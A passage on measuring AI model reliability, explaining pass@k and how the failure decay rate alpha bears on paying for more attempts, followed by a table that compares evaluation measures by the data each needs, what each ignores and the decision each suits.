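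Even in a proof search, a tester who knows how many attempts the user can afford should measure pass@k at that number, because pass@k includes the effect of first-attempt accuracy. α is useful for deciding whether to pay for more attempts. In the power-law range, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the unsolved share by 2^(−(α−1)). About 35 per cent of the previously unsolved items remain unsolved if α = 2.5, and 79 per cent if α = 1.34. In the second case, the money may be better spent on another model.

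| Measure | Data needed | What it ignores | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure decay rate, α | Thousands of failure counts, from rankings or long series of attempts | First-attempt accuracy, severity, and whether the user can recognise a correct answer | Whether to pay for more attempts when a program can check each one |
| Failure probability under an operational profile | A representative sample of real tasks, with their frequencies | How many retries a failed task would need | Whether to release a system to a particular group of users |
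| Rare-failure estimate by the cross-entropy method | A generator of test inputs with adjustable values, and automatic marking | Failures on inputs that the generator can't produce | Which of several highly accurate models to use, and which inputs to fix |
| pass^k | At least k runs of every task | How close a failed run came to success, and how often users need each task | Whether to automate a job that must go right every time |
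| 50% or 80% time horizon | Tasks of many lengths, with human completion times | Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length | How long a task to give an agent |
| Severity slope | Severity scores for a large sample of errors | How often errors occur | Which of two models with similar error rates needs closer review |
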